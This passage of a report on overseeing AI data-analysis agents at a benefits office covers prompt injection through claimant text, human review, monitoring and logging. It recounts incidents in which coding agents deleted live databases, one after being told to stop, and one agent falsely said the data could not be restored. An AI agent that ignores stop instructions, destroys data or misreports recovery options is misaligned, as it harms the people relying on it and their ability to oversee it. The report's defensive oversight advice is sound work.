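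Restoring the old table doesn't reverse everything that happened in the meantime. The office may have sent letters or paid claimants, and the overpayment report may contain figures from the faulty version. Each report should record which version of the data it used, so that staff can find and correct the affected results. The office should also practise restoring a table before the agent starts work, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

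### Instructions hidden in the data

A language model receives both its instructions and the data it reads as text, and it can confuse the two. If a claim form, email or web page contains a passage worded as an instruction, the agent may follow it, which is called prompt injection. The person who wrote the text needs no access to the office's systems, because the agent brings the text in as part of its normal work.

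The benefits office accepts free-text notes and documents from the public, so even an agent that reads only internal records will read text written by outsiders. An instruction planted in that text could lead the agent to leave a household off a list, change a summary or look up unrelated records. Telling the agent to ignore such instructions may help, but the office shouldn't rely on that alone.

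IMDA suggests mapping how untrusted data move through a system, a method known as taint tracing. The office could list every field that a claimant can fill in, then mark each step where the agent reads that field and each action it could take afterwards. If the overpayment report needs only dates and amounts, the simplest protection is to leave free text out of the report's data.

Where a task needs free text, the office could split the work between two agents. The first, with no access to other records, reads the document and fills in a fixed form with entries such as "employer" and "monthly income". The second analyses the forms. The first agent can still enter a false income, but it has few ways to pass on an instruction if a program accepts only numbers, dates and values from a fixed list.

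Blocking outbound channels limits the damage if a prompt injection succeeds. The agent shouldn't be able to send email, upload files or contact arbitrary websites. The office also needs to block less obvious routes, such as links or images in a report that contact an outside server when someone opens the report. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, data leave the office whenever the agent works. That connection needs its own contract and security checks, and the network should block all other outbound connections.

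These measures don't protect the result itself. An agent with no outbound channel can still put a manipulated figure in the overpayment report, so someone must check the figure against a source that the injected text couldn't influence.

### Checking small groups

A report can reveal personal information without naming anyone. If a table shows that one household in a district owes money because of an undeclared disability payment, neighbours may guess which household. Before releasing a table, a program should check how many households are behind each figure and withhold or combine groups below a set minimum.

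The minimum alone isn't enough, because a reader may be able to recover a hidden figure by subtraction. If the office publishes a city total and the totals for every district except one, subtracting the published districts from the city total gives the missing figure. The program therefore has to hide at least one more district or publish broader groups.

A data agent makes it easier to work out one household's data by subtracting one total from another, because staff can ask many slightly different questions. For example, a user might learn that 41 households in a district owe $61,500 in total, then ask for the same total without households that include a disabled person and learn that 40 households owe $60,000. Both groups are large, but the difference shows that the one household with a disabled person owes $1,500. To prevent this, the office could restrict users to fixed groupings or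 have a program compare each request with earlier ones. Fixed groupings are simpler and more reliable, but they make the agent less flexible.

Large groups can also reveal information when everyone in them has the same result. If a table shows that all 25 households in a shelter are under investigation, anyone who knows a resident learns that the resident's household is under investigation. The check should look for such groups too, and for totals that come mostly from a single household.

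These rules matter most when results go to people who aren't allowed to see the underlying records. A caseworker who can already open a household's file learns nothing new from results for a small group, but the city council or the public might.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to stop making changes. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he later did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and live databases.

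That separation would have contained the error if the agent's login had worked only in the development database. The agent could still have ignored the instruction, but it would have deleted only a test copy. Restoring the data limited the damage, but Lemkin first had to discover that the agent was wrong to say it couldn't be restored. Recovery instructions should therefore come from the people who run the database, and staff should be able to follow them without the agent.

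In the PocketOS case from spring 2026, an agent working in a test environment reportedly deleted the live database and its backups. Credentials valid only in the test environment would have protected the live data. Even if that limit had failed, keeping backups under a separate account that the agent couldn't use would have allowed a faster recovery.

Both cases involved coding agents, but a data agent with similar permissions could do the same damage. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, includes attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. The benefits office could log in to a test copy of its systems with the agent's credentials and try to delete a table, read a hidden column, open another district's records and contact an outside website. If any attempt succeeds, the office should fix the permissions before the agent starts work.

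## Human review and how well it works

Access limits can stop an agent from deleting a table, but not from reporting a total that is three times too high. Organisations mostly rely on people to catch such errors. How much this helps depends on where in the analysis the agent must stop for approval and how many errors the reviewer catches.

### Where to put the checkpoints

An analysis has six natural places for a checkpoint, shown here with examples from the benefits office.

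| Checkpoint | What a reviewer can catch | What the reviewer can't see there |
|---|---|---|
| Question and estimand | The agent plans to count estimated overpayments, but the head wants only confirmed ones | Anything about the data |
| Data selection | The agent chose payments as issued instead of corrected payments, or left out a month | How it will combine the tables |
| Plan | It intends to blame slow processing without comparing similar households | Whether the code will follow the plan |
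| Code | A join counts each overpayment three times | Whether the code answers the question the head had in mind |
| Result | The total disagrees with the finance ledger | Wrong figures that look plausible and have nothing to check them against |
| Release | The text overstates the finding, or a small group reveals a household | Most of the choices behind the figures |

Suppose the agent leaves out cases under appeal. At the first checkpoint, the reviewer reads "confirmed overpayments, excluding appeals" and can correct it in a minute. The exclusion is harder to spot in the code, where it is one condition in perhaps 200 lines. It may appear in a footnote of the final report or not at all, and a total of $340,000 looks as reasonable as the correct $400,000.

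Reviewing only the final report misses the most, because a reader can check whether the text matches the tables and whether the numbers are plausible, but can't see the options that the agent rejected or never considered. Even reviewers with PhD-level statistical training accepted most of the selectively searched reports in the study by Miao and colleagues. Late corrections also take more work, because the agent has to redo everything that followed the mistake. The case for early checkpoints rests mostly on logic, though, since the experiments described below each test one kind of review and don't compare the six positions.

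Early checkpoints can't replace later ones, because an agent with an approved plan to "join payments to households" can still write a join that triples the total. For the overpayment report, a person could approve the definition and plan before the agent runs anything, then check the result against the ledger. The code needs a full review only when it changes, since the office can reuse the same code every quarter.

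People seem to review plans more closely than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Part of the gap may come from users' preferences, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. IMDA suggests letting reviewers edit a plan as well as approve or reject it.

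### Approving every step

When an agent asks permission before each action, the person reviewing its requests may stop reading them, because there are many and nearly all are harmless. The agent is then less closely supervised than it seems.

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands when they review permission requests. The study used 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the research company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

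Anthropic published these results in support of making its automated check the default, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects. But even if such people caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. The automated check doesn't solve the problem for data analysis either, because it screens for destructive or otherwise harmful actions, and a query that leaves out cases under appeal doesn't count as one.

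People who check an agent's code carefully can still be careless about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning reviewers about the risks may not be enough. The developers described their own habits and weren't a representative sample.

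### Approving critical steps

The alternative is to ask for human approval less often. IMDA recommends requiring it for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Users can add their own limits. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

One of IMDA's case studies describes how the technology company Tencent does this in its coding agent. The agent can read files freely but needs approval to change them, which lasts only for the current session. When it proposes a complex command, it explains the command and any side effects in plain language. At the benefits office, a request to approve a database update could similarly read "Replace 212 blank incomes with zero. This raises the overpayment total by $38,000" (invented figures). A reviewer who would have approved the update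 from the SQL alone might well object after reading this explanation.

This example also shows a problem with choosing checkpoints by type of action. Filling blank fields in a staging table is easy to reverse and needs no special permission, yet it can change the finding. A data agent needs checkpoints for analytical decisions as well as for dangerous actions. The office could require approval whenever the agent changes a definition, drops more than a set share of records or fills in missing values. Where possible, an ordinary program should trigger these checkpoints instead of the agent, since Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential.

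### Watching with the power to stop

A supervisor can also let the agent work and step in only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users move in this direction. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's request and the agent's next stop.)

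Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the product's default settings push new users towards manual approval. The figures also count interruptions but not the errors users caught or missed.

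The pattern may not carry over to data analysis. Almost all of these sessions involved software, which people can run and test before they release it, whereas the benefits office can't run a test to find out why overpayments rose. Anthropic expects supervision to change more slowly, or differently, where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

Watching an agent work is most useful for problems that are visible while there is still time to act, such as an agent that keeps repeating a failed query. It offers little protection against a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, which reportedly took nine seconds, or against a silent error, because the supervisor would see no reason to stop the agent.

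### How many errors remain after review

Let e be the share of analyses that are wrong and c the catch rate, which is the share of those wrong analyses that a reviewer rejects or corrects. Let f be the share of correct analyses that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The share of accepted analyses that are still wrong is:

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose 20% of the benefits agent's 300 monthly analyses are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong analyses but also rejects 5% of the correct ones (all figures are invented). Of the 60 wrong analyses, the reviewer rejects 36 and accepts 24. Of the 240 correct ones, the reviewer rejects 12 and accepts 228. The office therefore accepts 252 analyses, of which 24, or about 9.5%, are wrong.

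The table shows how the result changes if f stays at 5%.

| Wrong before review | Catch rate | Wrong among accepted analyses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 60% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 60% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 2.2% |

When reviewers catch 14% of errors, close to the rate in Anthropic's test, review hardly changes the final error rate. Making the agent more accurate can help as much as improving review. Cutting the agent's error rate from 20% to 5% lowers the final error rate slightly more than raising the share of errors caught from 60% to 90%.

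Mistaken rejections matter more as the agent improves. If only 5% of the 300 analyses were wrong, the reviewer would catch nine wrong ones and reject about 14 correct ones. If someone rechecks the rejected analyses, the mistaken rejections only waste time. But if the reviewer replaces each rejected figure with their own, and their figure is wrong wherever the agent's was right, review adds more errors than it removes.

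The office also needs a plan for analyses that the reviewer rightly rejects. Sending the same question back to the agent may produce the same mistake, because agents often fail on a question every time they try it. The reviewer should identify the faulty step, or a person should do that part of the work.

### What happens when people check AI analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people much like the managers who receive a data agent's reports. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-made analyses of a company's sales data and asked them to list the shortcomings. The participants saw a plain-language account of the methods and results, but no code. Each task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus.

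The participants didn't catch any of the flaws consistently, and each missed some that were serious enough to cause a bad decision. They were better at noticing wrong steps than missing ones. For example, most didn't notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored the season, even though they worked in marketing.

In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps. One analysis was supposed to examine prices from $800 to $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this flaw in the new format, compared with five of ten in the original format. When each step also listed alternative methods, only four of nine noticed it. Clear steps may therefore help people notice simple flaws, while extra technical detail can distract from them.

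These surveys were small and used Llama 3.1, which is now well behind the best models. Newer models would probably make fewer such obvious mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder for reviewers to find. Virk and Liu had also corrected the explanations by hand to match the code, a safeguard most offices won't have.

*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 22 analysts checked AI-made analyses. Those comfortable with code read it directly. Others preferred written explanations, or went back to the original data when they couldn't tell how an intermediate result was produced. A checkpoint should therefore give reviewers the intermediate tables and original data along with the agent's summary. IMDA also says that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so reviewers shouldn't treat it as evidence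 that the agent followed the plan.

Review works better when the person has a specific list to check against documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing debt cases, in which a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The reviewers decided whether each case met a series of legal requirements. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and their review time fell by more than 25%. Their task is similar to checking a flagged household against its payslips and claim forms, but much less like judging whether a regression explains a rise in overpayments.

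### Automation bias and the quality of the agent

Automation bias can affect experts too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

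The same source describes a 2022 experiment in which recruiters given better AI advice read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those given deliberately imperfect advice. Both experiments predate current models, but they concern people's attention more than the technology. If the recruiters' behaviour is typical, the catch rate could fall as the benefits agent improves, and an office that measured it only once would overestimate its protection.

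A larger body of research compares people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

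People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When the same researchers used bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

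Most of that evidence comes from older systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022–23. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, an update limited to generative AI that used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the underlying data may be wrong.

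Neither analysis measures how well reviewers catch silent errors. In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is more like an investigator looking at a flag than an analyst checking a join. The findings are still a reason not to ask a reviewer simply to second-guess an agent that is usually right. Reviewers are more likely to help if they have information the agent lacks, such as the finance ledger or a phone call to the claimant. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although it can't show that the division of labour was the cause.

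### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

An office can't calculate its catch rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. It can measure the rate by seeding the outputs with known errors and calculating the share that reviewers reject or correct. Anthropic's test with the dangerous command worked this way.

For the benefits office, the steps could be:

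1. An analyst who doesn't review the agent's work takes analyses that two people have independently confirmed as correct.
2. The analyst changes one thing in each, such as a join, a date range or an exclusion, and updates the tables and text to match.
3. The altered analyses enter the normal review queue, in the normal format, mixed with real ones.
4. After the reviewer decides, a program removes every altered analysis so that none can reach a report or an investigator.
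5. The office records which errors the reviewer caught, and tells the reviewer afterwards.

Reviewers should know that the office uses seeded errors, but not when. The office should also count how many unaltered, correct analyses reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

The choice of seeded errors largely determines the result. If all the seeded totals are ten times too high, the catch rate will look excellent. The set should resemble the agent's real mistakes and include omissions, which are hard to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted. To test for omissions at the benefits office, an analyst could delete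 the sentence explaining that the total excludes appeals.

Litvak's results also suggest that reviewers with different strengths can catch errors that others miss. But using them together also adds up their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports on both error detection and false alarms for an earlier AI checker of research papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 83% of the problems it flagged in a separate set of papers. A checker like this could reduce the number of errors that reach a human reviewer, but the office would still need to test the checker and reviewer together, because reviewers might check less carefully if they knew that software had already checked the work.

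IMDA recommends two simpler indicators. The first is how often reviewers reject or modify the agent's actions, which IMDA calls the human override rate and this report calls the correction rate. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically. The second is response time, since very quick approvals can be a sign of fatigue or automation bias. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

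Both indicators are easy to collect because the review system already records them, but they are only warning signs. A low correction rate can come from a good agent or an inattentive reviewer. A slow response may only mean that the reviewer left the window open during lunch. The office could use the indicators to decide whom to test with seeded errors and when, for instance after a month in which one reviewer approved most overpayment drafts within two minutes.

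### When oversight excuses a flawed system

The policy scholar Ben Green made a more basic objection to human review in 2022, arguing that people are unable to do what oversight rules require (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). Requiring oversight anyway, he wrote, can "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the algorithms' problems. He proposed relying mainly on institutional oversight instead.

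Suppose the benefits office uses a poor model to flag households and answers every criticism by saying that an investigator approves each flag. If she has two minutes per case and approves 39 out of 40, her approval adds little protection, but it makes the system look acceptable. When a family complains, her name is on the record. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite medical research that uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The person nearest the system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

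Defenders of human review can reply that these are faults of badly organised review. An office can test its reviewers with seeded errors and count review as a safeguard only once they catch a set share of them. It can keep the time for each check from shrinking as the queue grows. It can also give reviewers the authority to refuse, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly requires. That authority has little effect if reviewers have to justify delaying a report but not approving a wrong one.

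The office can also have a second analyst independently redo a sample of the agent's analyses. The analyst receives the question, the written definitions and the original data, but not the agent's code or answer. This avoids automation bias and can reveal things the agent left out. A different answer doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, because sound analyses can disagree. The office then has to find the choice that explains the difference.

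These measures address Green's criticism that review is a formality, provided that the office acts on what it finds. If its reviewers catch 14% of seeded errors, the criticism is true of that office. The measures don't help with a system that the office shouldn't be using. A flagging model that singles out poor neighbourhoods may describe each household accurately, so a reviewer who checks the flags one at a time will find nothing to reject. The office has to judge the model as a whole, and the managers who chose it and set the reviewers' workload should be accountable for the decision to use it.

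### Reviewer hours for 300 analyses a month

The office can estimate the cost of protected time. The table uses invented figures for review times and the number of analyses per task. Selective review covers a random tenth of staff queries and all analyses for other tasks.

| Task | Analyses a month | Time per review | Full review | Selective review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: staff queries | 240 | 20 minutes | 80 hours | 8 hours |
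| B: cleaning and joining | 16 | 90 minutes | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| C: overpayment report drafts | 4 | 6 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| D: flagged households | 40 | 1 hour | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Total | 300 | | 168 hours | 96 hours |

If a full-time reviewer has 120 hours a month for this work, full review requires 1.4 people. A single reviewer would have an average of 24 minutes per analysis, when the work needs about 34. That reviewer could approve each analysis after two minutes and finish in ten hours, and the records would still show that a person had reviewed all 300.

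Selective review saves 72 hours but lets more errors through. If 20% of analyses are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those in every task, about 50 wrong analyses a month would get past selective review, compared with 24 under full review. The additional 26 would all be answers to staff queries.

Reviewing the remaining queries would therefore take about 2.8 hours for each extra error caught. That could be worthwhile if a wrong answer typically wasted a colleague's afternoon. If only 5% of answers were wrong, catching each extra error would take about 11 hours, and the office would do better to spend the time elsewhere. The sample of 24 queries helps the office estimate how often answers are wrong, but it doesn't protect the people who receive the other 216 answers. A program should choose the sample at random after the agent has answered, so that neither staff nor the agent has advance information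 about which answers someone will check.

Selective review leaves one full-time reviewer with 24 spare hours a month. The office could use 20 of them for four independent re-analyses at five hours each. A second analyst could do these while the reviewer covers some of that analyst's other work. The remaining four hours would cover four seeded household flags a month, or 48 a year.

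## Monitoring after deployment

Human reviewers judge one analysis at a time, so they can miss a gradual change. If the benefits agent's error rate doubles over a summer, each reviewer may notice only one or two extra mistakes. Comparing the same measurements every month can reveal such a change, and good records let the office find which past results a fault affected.

### Recording enough to rebuild an analysis

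Suppose a councillor asks in December how the office arrived at a figure in its October overpayment report. By then staff have corrected some of the records, the supplier has updated the model, and the analyst who approved the draft has left. The office can answer properly only if it saved the following when it produced the report.

| Record | What it shows later |
|---|---|
| The question, with every follow-up | Whether the agent answered what the user asked, and whether the wording was leading |
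| Data version | Which records the agent could see that day |
| Model and prompt versions | Whether a change in either came just before an error |
| Code | How the agent selected, joined and calculated |
| Intermediate results, such as row counts after each join | The step at which a figure went wrong |
| Analyses tried and dropped | Whether other definitions gave other answers |
| Approvals | Who accepted the result, when, and what they saw |

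The code and the data version are enough to recalculate the figure. Asking the agent again may not reproduce it, because a language model can write different code each time. Many databases can restore a table to an earlier date, but often only one within the past few weeks, so the office should keep a permanent copy of the data behind anything it publishes.

The software around the agent should write the log, since the agent's own account may be incomplete. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the record of a failed run. Parts of the log also tend to sit in different systems, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented logs among the barriers to monitoring. If the database, the agent software and the approval system all stored the same identifier for each analysis, staff could match up the records.

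Logs can expose claimants. The office can reduce this risk by recording which data version the agent used instead of copying the records into the log, and by limiting who can read the log. The office still has to keep the log for as long as it might need to correct a published figure, which could be much longer than the six-month minimum in the EU AI Act. Once a quarter, someone who didn't work on a past report could try to reproduce it from the log alone.

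### Data, behaviour, results and use

The office has four things to watch: the incoming data, the agent's behaviour, the correctness of its results, and what people do with them.

Changes in incoming data, known as data drift, are the easiest to detect because a program can measure the data before the agent uses them. It can compare row counts, blank fields and typical values with those of earlier months. But averages can hide a change in a small group. Suppose the office introduces an online claim form that asks for weekly income and saves it in the column for monthly income. If 10% of claims come through the form, average income falls by only about 8%, which could look like normal variation. Calculating average income separately for each form would immediately reveal the error.

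The right answer can also change while the data look the same. If the city stops counting a disability payment as income, the correct result for the same household record changes. Statisticians call this concept drift, and the office will usually learn of it from a change in the rules rather than from the data.

A program can monitor the agent's behaviour by tracking which tables it opens, how many queries it runs and how often the database denies it access. IMDA suggests automatic alerts for unauthorised access attempts and for too many repeated tool calls. Behaviour matters even when the final result is right. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the test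 scored the run as a success.

The way people use the agent can change even if the agent stays the same. For example, if caseworkers start copying the agent's answers to staff queries into eligibility decisions, each wrong answer can do more harm. The office can count the questions that concern a single household, but Rao and colleagues point out that usage records give only a limited view of what users intend, so the office should also pick some answers at random and ask the people who received them what they did next.

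### Why correctness is the hardest to monitor

The office often learns the correct answer late or not at all. A caseworker may take months to confirm an estimated overpayment, and an appeal can take longer. In task D, investigations show whether the flagged households had broken the rules, but nobody investigates the others. The office can therefore learn what share of its flags were right, but not how many cases the agent missed. A question such as "Why has the sum gone up?" may never get a definitive answer.

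This is a common problem. The report by Rao and colleagues, also known as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It lists drift and the lack of reliable correct answers to compare with among the main barriers to monitoring whether a system still works. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication on 9 March 2026, sorts monitoring into six categories:

- whether the system works as intended
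- whether its service is consistent
- how people interact with it
- security
- compliance
- large-scale effects on people

AI 800-4 collects practitioners' views and doesn't test any monitoring method. Its review covers papers only up to June 2025. It is good evidence that organisations struggle with monitoring, but it doesn't establish how often they should monitor or what should trigger a new evaluation.

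Having another AI model check every analysis would be cheap, but current evidence doesn't support relying on it alone. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. The agents solved the task after that mistake in only 30.5% of runs. When six AI judges tried to find the first mistakes, the best score was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but every judge either flagged too many correct runs or missed real failures.

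The judges included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and newer models may do better. A small model that the researchers trained to find mistakes was more accurate than these judges. Still, a benefits office would have to test any such judge on its own analyses, and it lacks the correct answers needed for that test.

### Re-analysing a random sample

The office can produce some of those answers itself by having a second analyst independently redo a random sample each month. It can use seeded errors to measure how well reviewers work, and this re-analysis to estimate how many real errors they missed.

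The sample must come from the accepted analyses, because these are the ones people rely on. The analyst must use the data version recorded in the log, or later corrections to the records could look like mistakes by the agent. The office also needs a written rule for what counts as wrong, and should separately list differences that result from equally sound choices.

A system can have a low overall error rate and still perform poorly on some tasks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examines a system that uses a language model to extract social information, such as housing stability, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. At the benefits office, a random sample of 50 from about 300 analyses would include around 40 staff queries and seven flagged households,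 and about half the time it would include no draft of the overpayment report. The office should therefore also audit tasks C and D separately, and combine several months of results before drawing conclusions.

Another approach is to audit the analyses that seem most likely to be wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes selecting them by the AI's confidence scores, to keep the share of errors that escape below a target with as few audits as possible. This could catch more errors per hour, but the error rate in the audited analyses would no longer be a reliable estimate of the rate in all analyses. The method also assumes that auditors correct every error in the decisions they audit. If the second analyst finds only 80% of errors, a true rate of 10% will look like 8%.

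### An alarm at ten errors

Even if the agent doesn't change, the number of errors in the sample will vary from month to month. A control chart plots the count over time, with a limit above which the office investigates.

Suppose the office audits 50 accepted analyses a month, 10% of them are normally wrong, and the alarm goes off at 10 or more errors (all figures are invented). If p is the true error rate and errors are independent, the chance of an alarm in any month is:

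P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(50, x) pˣ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ˣ, summed from x = 10 to 50

At the normal error rate of 10%, the office expects five errors a month, and the rule gives a false alarm in about 2.5% of months, which means a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the rule has only about a 56% chance of detecting the change in the first month and about an 80% chance by the end of the second, so a month without an alarm is weak evidence that the error rate hasn't risen.

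The rule also forgets what happened before. Counts of seven, eight and nine in successive months never reach the limit, although together they are well above the 15 errors expected. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up such small excesses. If xₜ is the number of errors in month t, the running total is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Each month, the office adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts an allowance k, never letting the total fall below zero. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit h. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university slides, recommends setting k halfway between the normal level and the level the chart should detect. For a rise from 10% to 15%, or from 5 errors a month to 7.5, k would be 6.25, which the office could round to 6. If h is also 6, monthly counts of 7, 8 and 9 bring the total to 1, 3 and 6, so the alarm goes off in the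 third month.

The table shows the average wait for an alarm under each rule, calculated on the same assumptions and starting from a total of zero.

| True error rate | 10 or more errors in a month | CUSUM with k = 6, h = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (false alarm) | 41 months | 56 months |
| 15% | 4.8 months | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 1.8 months | 2.1 months |

With these settings, the CUSUM chart gives fewer false alarms and detects the small rise slightly sooner, but it is slower when the rate doubles. The office could use both rules, but it would get more false alarms than with either alone. Neither rule detects a small rise quickly, because 50 analyses don't contain much information.

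Errors in data work often cluster, so the counts will probably vary more and cause false alarms more than 2.5% of the time. After a year, the office could reset its limits using the variation it has seen. The limits also need to change if the number of audits does, since ten errors among 80 analyses is a lower error rate than ten among 50. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) recommends adjusting the limits so that the chance of a false alarm stays constant.

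Reviewer time may be the biggest obstacle. The office had enough to spare for four five-hour re-analyses a month. If a staff query took 30 minutes to redo and everything else five hours, 50 audits would take about 70 hours. At four a month, they would take about a year, and by then an unnoticed fault could have affected thousands of analyses. An office without time for the larger sample should put more effort into checks on the incoming data, which take little time to repeat.

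### Failures that stayed silent for weeks

Some faults get past every automated check. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal-assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a nightly digest. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed but the automated checks showed no problem. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

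In one incident, a badly encoded character made a request fail, and a logging fault saved the error messages where the next step expected data. The language model turned the error messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a normal digest. In the longest incident, a backup failed for 60 days. The diagnostic tools couldn't read the disk either, but they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal.

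The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks, yet people found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the earlier checks would have fully caught none of them, and that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring.

Wu states several limits. The study covered one system on one computer, and its two operators, Wu and an AI assistant, classified the failures without an independent check. It omits failures that nobody has found yet. It also omits those that tests caught in time, so it understates the value of testing. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The AI assistant also drafted the paper, although the incident reports are public. The figures are weak evidence of how often a data agent would fail, but the incidents show how a check can fail without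 anyone noticing.

The benefits office could easily copy two of Wu's practices. One is to spend half an hour a week reading finished output as its recipient would. The other is to break something on purpose and confirm that the right check catches it. Wu found 67 checks that had been passing for months without running any code, and found them only because one such test set off no alarm.

### What a change should trigger

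Many faults begin with a deliberate change to the system. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes need a review and sorting them by risk. Small edits to a prompt might get a light review, while a new model or a change in autonomy would get a full one. A change that affects high-stakes decisions might require an immediate new risk assessment.

Sorting changes by component works poorly for data analysis because a small edit can change the answer. For example, replacing "overpayments" with "confirmed overpayments" in a standing instruction could remove $150,000 from the office's total. The office should judge a change by its effect on results, which it can measure by rerunning a fixed set of past analyses whose answers two people have confirmed.

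| Change | What can go wrong | What to do before using it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new model makes different choices from the same prompt | Rerun the whole fixed set several times and examine every answer that differs |
| Prompt or standing instruction | A definition or the purpose of a task changes | Rerun the tasks that use it, and reassess the impact if the purpose has changed |
| Data schema (the structure of tables and columns) | A column keeps its name but holds something else | Check units, categories and row counts on a copy, then update the code and data descriptions |
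| Tool | The agent gains an action, or a default setting changes | Repeat the tests of forbidden actions and rerun the tasks that use the tool |

The office should make one change at a time so that the cause of any difference is clear. It should also keep the old version ready to restore, mark the date of each change on its control charts and restart the CUSUM total at zero. If the model is new, the office also needs to consider whether evidence collected with the old one still applies.

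Some changes come from outside the office. A supplier may update a hosted model, or another department may alter a form. The office can ask the supplier for a fixed model version and rerun a few of the confirmed analyses every week to detect unannounced changes. The people who maintain the claim form need to know that the agent depends on it, because only they can warn the office before the data change.

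### From an alarm to a corrected report

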